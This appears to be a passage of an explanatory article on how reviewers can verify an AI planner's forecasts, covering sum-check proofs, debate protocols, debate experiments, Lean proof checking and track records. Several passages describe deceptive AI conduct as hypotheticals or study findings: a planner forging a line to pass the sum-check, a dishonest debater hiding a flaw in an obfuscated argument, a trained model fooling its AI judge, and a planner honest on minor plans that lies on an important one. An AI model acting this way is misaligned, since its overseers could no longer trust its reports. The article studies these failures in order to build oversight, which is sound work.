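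The reviewer must pick each number after the planner has sent its line. A planner that knew the first number would be 3 could send 41 + 24X. This line adds up to the false total of 5 but gives the correct value of 12 at X = 3, so the reviewer would not notice the lie.

Four numbers are easy to add without this protocol. If g had 40 variables, there would be about 1.1 trillion values to add, but the protocol would take only 40 rounds and the reviewer would still evaluate g only once. With a prime near 2.3 × 10¹⁸ instead of 101, and no variable raised to a power above one, a false claim would pass the check less than once in 10¹⁶ attempts.

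### From sums to simulations

In *Delegating computation* (2008), Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum showed how a server can run a computation for a client and prove the result correct. Their method describes the computation as a series of layers, each computed from the one before by simple operations. A sum-check turns a claim about one layer into a claim about a random combination of the values in the previous layer. Repeating this leads back to a claim about the starting data, which the client can check directly.

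*Delegating Computation*, a handout by Mašková (2024), states that an honest prover always succeeds and that a single run catches a dishonest one at least half the time, so twenty independent runs miss it less than once in a million. The number of bits exchanged grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers, and only slowly with the size of each layer. For rule 30, the number of cell updates grows with the square of the number of rows, but the number of bits exchanged grows only a little faster than the number of rows. The reviewer therefore avoids most of the work that comes from the simulation's width, but still has to do work that grows with its length, and irreducible processes are long chains of steps.

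In other protocols, the verifier's time depends less on the length of the computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) cites one by Reingold and colleagues in which that time grows with the square of the memory used and hardly at all with the number of steps. If a row of 1,000 cells runs for a trillion steps, the square of the memory is about a million, while the full run takes 10¹⁵ cell updates. The verifier's actual time would be higher, because these figures leave out constant factors and logarithms. The method saves no time for rule 30 started from one black cell, because the row keeps getting wider.

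These guarantees hold even against a prover with unlimited computing power, as long as it can't foresee the random questions. Some shorter proofs take very little time to check, however long the computation was, but they rest on cryptographic assumptions. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) note in *How to Avoid Debate* that such proofs are already widely used in practice and are secure only against provers with limited computing power. A reviewer who relies on one assumes that the planner hasn't found a way to break the cryptography.

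A related question, P versus NP, is whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. It was still open in early December 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Dual proofs of the longstanding 'VP versus VNP' conjecture*. The 2 percent bound in the example holds either way, because it depends only on how often two lines can meet. But if P equalled NP, the usual cryptographic assumptions would be false, and a planner could in principle forge the shorter proofs.

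### Debate about questions of judgement

Classical interactive proofs require a mathematically defined computation. The case for a plan may also depend on human judgements, such as whether a study is sound or whether people would find an outcome acceptable. Chen and colleagues model human judgement as an oracle, a source of answers whose inner workings the protocol can't use. No method with a single prover works for every computation that uses such an oracle, but they found one that works if a few wrong answers can't change the result. If the result would stay the same with up to 5 percent of the answers wrong, the reviewer needs to check only on the order of 20 answers, however many there are.

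Debate adds a second AI system that argues against the first. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018. Suppose a planner has an argument with a trillion steps, and its opponent says there is a mistake. The planner states what the argument has established by the halfway point, and the opponent says which half contains the mistake. After 40 rounds of halving, one step is left, and the reviewer judges only that step.

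Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proved that debates can settle very long arguments with a fixed number of human judgements. The honest side needs little more computing than the argument takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. One intended use is checking a model's long argument that a plan it proposes will have the desired outcome.

Their method can also handle disagreement among people. In one example, an AI reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps students learn excludes a study because of a flaw, and estimates that three quarters of people would agree about the flaw. If its opponent objects, human raters judge the study, and the AI wins if about three quarters of them agree.

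The main limitation is that the argument must consist of steps a person could check, given enough time. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras recognise that a very powerful AI may do computations that have no such written argument of manageable length.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Debate may also fail when both sides know that an argument is wrong but neither can find the mistake. Suppose a dishonest AI claims that a 600-digit number is prime, although it is the product of two 300-digit primes. A quick test shows both sides that the number has factors, but no known method on an ordinary computer finds them in a reasonable time. The dishonest AI splits the range of possible factors into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. The opponent has to dispute one interval and can only guess which. This is the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described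 in 2020 after it came up in experiments.

The problem is less serious when both sides can run the simulation, because the opponent can compare its own run with the planner's record and find the first step where they differ. But an argument that a plan will never cause a famine may contain claims that neither side can settle by calculation.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the opponent's task. The prover still splits its claim into smaller ones, but the opponent, called the estimator, now gives each a probability of being true. The prover must then pick a claim whose probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. In the example of the 600-digit number, the estimator could give each of the ten intervals a one-in-ten chance of containing the smaller factor. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either,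 so it can't reliably point to a large error and earns little.

The method depends on several assumptions:

- An honest prover must be able to answer the smaller claims correctly.
- The argument must be stable, which means that small errors in the smaller claims can have only a limited effect on the conclusion.
- The prover must split each claim into only a few parts, because the estimator's work grows exponentially with their number.

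The revised paper of July 2026 corrects an error in the original theorem's definition of stability. Even with this correction, the estimator's guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so it doesn't rule out a wrong verdict on a particular plan.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol for the same kinds of problem that works for each individual question. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 studies support it, and an AI called Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 studies support it, so Alice must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Her opponent, Bob, has about a one-in-four chance of finding an error by picking one of the 66 at random. If the argument had three such levels, with each claim resting on 99 claims in the level below, each run would have about a one-in-64 chance of finding an error. Around 290 runs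 would find one 99 percent of the time, whereas the full argument has 970,299 claims at the bottom level.

If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 studies support the claim, a single error would overturn the result, so Bob can win by showing that her argument is too sensitive to error. This protects the reviewer from fragile arguments, but it also means rejecting some that are correct. The argument for a plan that succeeds only if all of its hundred steps go right is fragile in the same way.

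Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as an oracle can do substantially better. To check more fragile arguments with less work, researchers would have to use known structure in how people judge.

All these results assume that somebody is willing and able to argue the honest side. Chen and colleagues doubt that developers can count on having two equally capable AIs, one of them truthful. Two copies of one planner are equally capable, but they may share blind spots. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) also assumes that human answers are reliable enough to reward correct arguments.

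### Experiments with debate

The latest experiments suggest debate helps people somewhat. In a study by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, 507 people judged claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. In the main experiment, participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. When a single AI argued for one answer, accuracy did not improve.

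Since there were two options, 57.6 percent is not far above guessing. The researchers had balanced the groups so that about half the participants started with a mistaken belief about the topic. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

Rhetoric can also sway human judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In some debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early framing of the evidence. These manipulations shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was right. The researchers had first tested the manipulations on AI judges and kept only those that swayed at least one, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect.

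Results with AI judges are mixed. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85 to 90 percent but may have lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85 to 79 percent. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual puzzles. A critic helped the weaker judge in three pairs. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. Further rounds of argument after the first critique made no measurable difference.

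A judge can also become less reliable when another AI trains against it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker AI judge accepted its answer. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7 percent with the critic and 72.6 percent without, compared with 77.3 percent when the researchers used the true answers as the reward. The critic helped only after they limited the length of its critiques, because it had learned to win by writing at length.

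The researchers in all four studies could score the verdicts because they already knew the right answers. A reviewer of a ten-year plan has no known answers to check against, so these experiments can't show how often debate would lead that reviewer to the right decision.

### Proofs that nobody has understood yet

Mathematicians already accept some results before anyone understands them. The 2016 proof that solved the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, for instance, takes up about 200 terabytes, far too much for a person to read, but a computer has checked it.

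Many mathematicians write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. Lean's central idea, as Subramanian (2026) describes it in *Lecture 14*, is that a small trusted program, the kernel, checks proofs that may come from an untrusted source. It doesn't matter whether a mathematician or an AI wrote the proof. For example, De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean* that Alexeev and Mixon resolved a problem for which Paul Erdős had offered $1,000, and that they had ChatGPT write the Lean proof. Other programs can also check proofs exported from Lean, so a reviewer doesn't have to rely on a single kernel.

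Lean doesn't save the computer any steps, since its kernel has to check the whole proof. A proof of rule 30's billionth row that just followed the rule would be about as long as the simulation. But the kernel doesn't have to repeat the search that found the proof, and the reader doesn't have to understand the proof.

Somebody does have to understand the theorem's statement. If a definition accidentally counts 1 as a prime number, Lean may accept a correct proof of a theorem that nobody meant to prove. The statement is usually much shorter than the proof, so understanding it is manageable in mathematics. It would be much harder for a plan, because the reviewer would have to state precisely what counts as a good outcome.

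Theoretical computer scientists are deciding how much understanding to ask of authors. Feige (2026) observes in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that work done almost entirely by AI, and comparable in quality to papers at the major conferences, is becoming more common. The program committee of STOC 2027, one of those conferences, argues in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may still use AI, but the committee limits them to five submissions each and requires a video in which an author explains the work.

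A machine-checked proof can show that a result is correct, but the conference also wants someone who can explain it. Plan reviewers have a practical reason to want this too, because someone who understands a prediction is more likely to notice what its formal statement leaves out.

### A correct run of the wrong model

A proof that a computation is correct shows only that the planner ran a stated model on stated data. For the supply network, it might show that no hospital in the simulation goes more than three days without insulin. If the model wrongly leaves out hoarding by managers, real hospitals may run out even though the proof is valid.

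The same is true if the predictive model is a network with a trillion weights. Anyone could check each multiplication, so a proof could show that these weights produced this forecast. That would expose a planner that made up its forecast or secretly used another model, but it wouldn't show that the forecast is right. Proofs about a network's accuracy, such as those for small transformers that find the largest of four numbers, require a mathematical definition of the right answer, and nobody has one for next year's insulin supply.

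The reviewer also has to choose which property to check, as when searching a simulation's records. Debate can help because the opponent may raise a problem the reviewer hadn't thought of, but the reviewer still has to decide whether it matters.

### Track records

A reviewer can also judge a predictive model by how its earlier forecasts turned out, as people do with weather forecasts. The reviewer doesn't need to understand how the model works to do this.

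One common test is calibration. A model is calibrated if events to which it gives a 90 percent chance happen about 90 percent of the time. Out of 1,000 independent forecasts at 90 percent, about 900 should come true, and chance would rarely move the figure by more than 20 or 30. If only 800 come true, the model is overconfident. Calibration alone doesn't make a model useful, though. In a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, a model that gives a 30 percent chance of rain every day is calibrated, but its forecasts don't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella.

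A good overall record can hide poor forecasts for unusual plans. Suppose a planner gives each of 1,000 plans a 95 percent chance of success. Of these, 980 are routine and succeed 96 percent of the time, while the other 20 are new kinds of plan and succeed only half the time. About 951 plans succeed in total, so the planner looks almost perfectly calibrated. But a reviewer who trusts its forecast for the next new kind of plan will expect a 95 percent chance of success when the actual chance is about 50 percent.

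Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about methods that use past data to decide when to accept an AI's answer. The guarantees of these methods depend on how well the data represent the cases in which people will use the system. A planner that searches through millions of options is likely to pick an unusual one, for which there are few comparable past cases. The sum-check bound applies to each claim separately and needs no past data.

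Rare disasters are even harder to test for. If a planner has carried out 1,000 plans without a disaster, the risk could still be about 0.3 percent per plan, since a risk that high would produce no disasters about 5 percent of the time. Showing with the same confidence that the risk is below one in a million would take about three million plans without a disaster. Nobody can wait for that much evidence when each plan takes ten years.

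Simulated tests provide more cases, but they share the simulator's mistakes. A planner could also forecast honestly on thousands of minor plans and then lie about an important one. A track record is therefore most useful for frequent, similar decisions with quick results, such as restocking shops, where the reviewer can also correct mistakes as they appear.

### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

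*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2026) proves that no system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning, which seems at first to rule out a planner that people can rely on. In the paper, a system is accurate if it never makes a false claim, although it may answer "don't know". It is trusted if people assume that it is accurate, whether because of proofs, tests or both. It has human-level reasoning if it can solve every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

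The proof uses a program that queries the system about whether that same program will stop within T steps. If the system predicts that it won't, the program stops at once. Otherwise it runs forever.

The program stops if the system quickly answers "it won't stop" and runs forever if the system quickly answers "it will stop", so both answers are false. An accurate system that answers in time must therefore answer "don't know", and the program then never stops. Anyone who trusts the system can prove in a few lines that the program never stops, but the system can't give that answer in time without making it false. If T is a trillion, the system would need nearly a trillion steps before it could safely give the right answer.

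The result also applies to planning, because running a program is like moving through a series of states towards a goal. For any accurate and trusted deterministic system, there is a planning problem for which it answers "don't know" even though a short proof shows that the goal is unreachable. Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version for systems that only have to be calibrated to within 25 percentage points.

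This limits planners much less than it may seem to. The definition of human-level reasoning is so strict that a system fails it by missing one problem, even if it solves every problem anyone cares about. The problems in the proof are built around the system's own answers, whereas insulin deliveries usually don't depend on what the planner says about them. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems, and they don't argue that people reason better in general. Developers could also build a new system that solves the problem the old one missed, although the new system would miss a problem of its own.

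The person's advantage in the proof depends entirely on assuming that the system is accurate. Someone who trusts an inaccurate system can follow the same reasoning to a false conclusion. The theorem doesn't help a reviewer find out whether that trust is justified. It does give a reason to let a planner answer "don't know", because a system that had to answer every question would sometimes be wrong.
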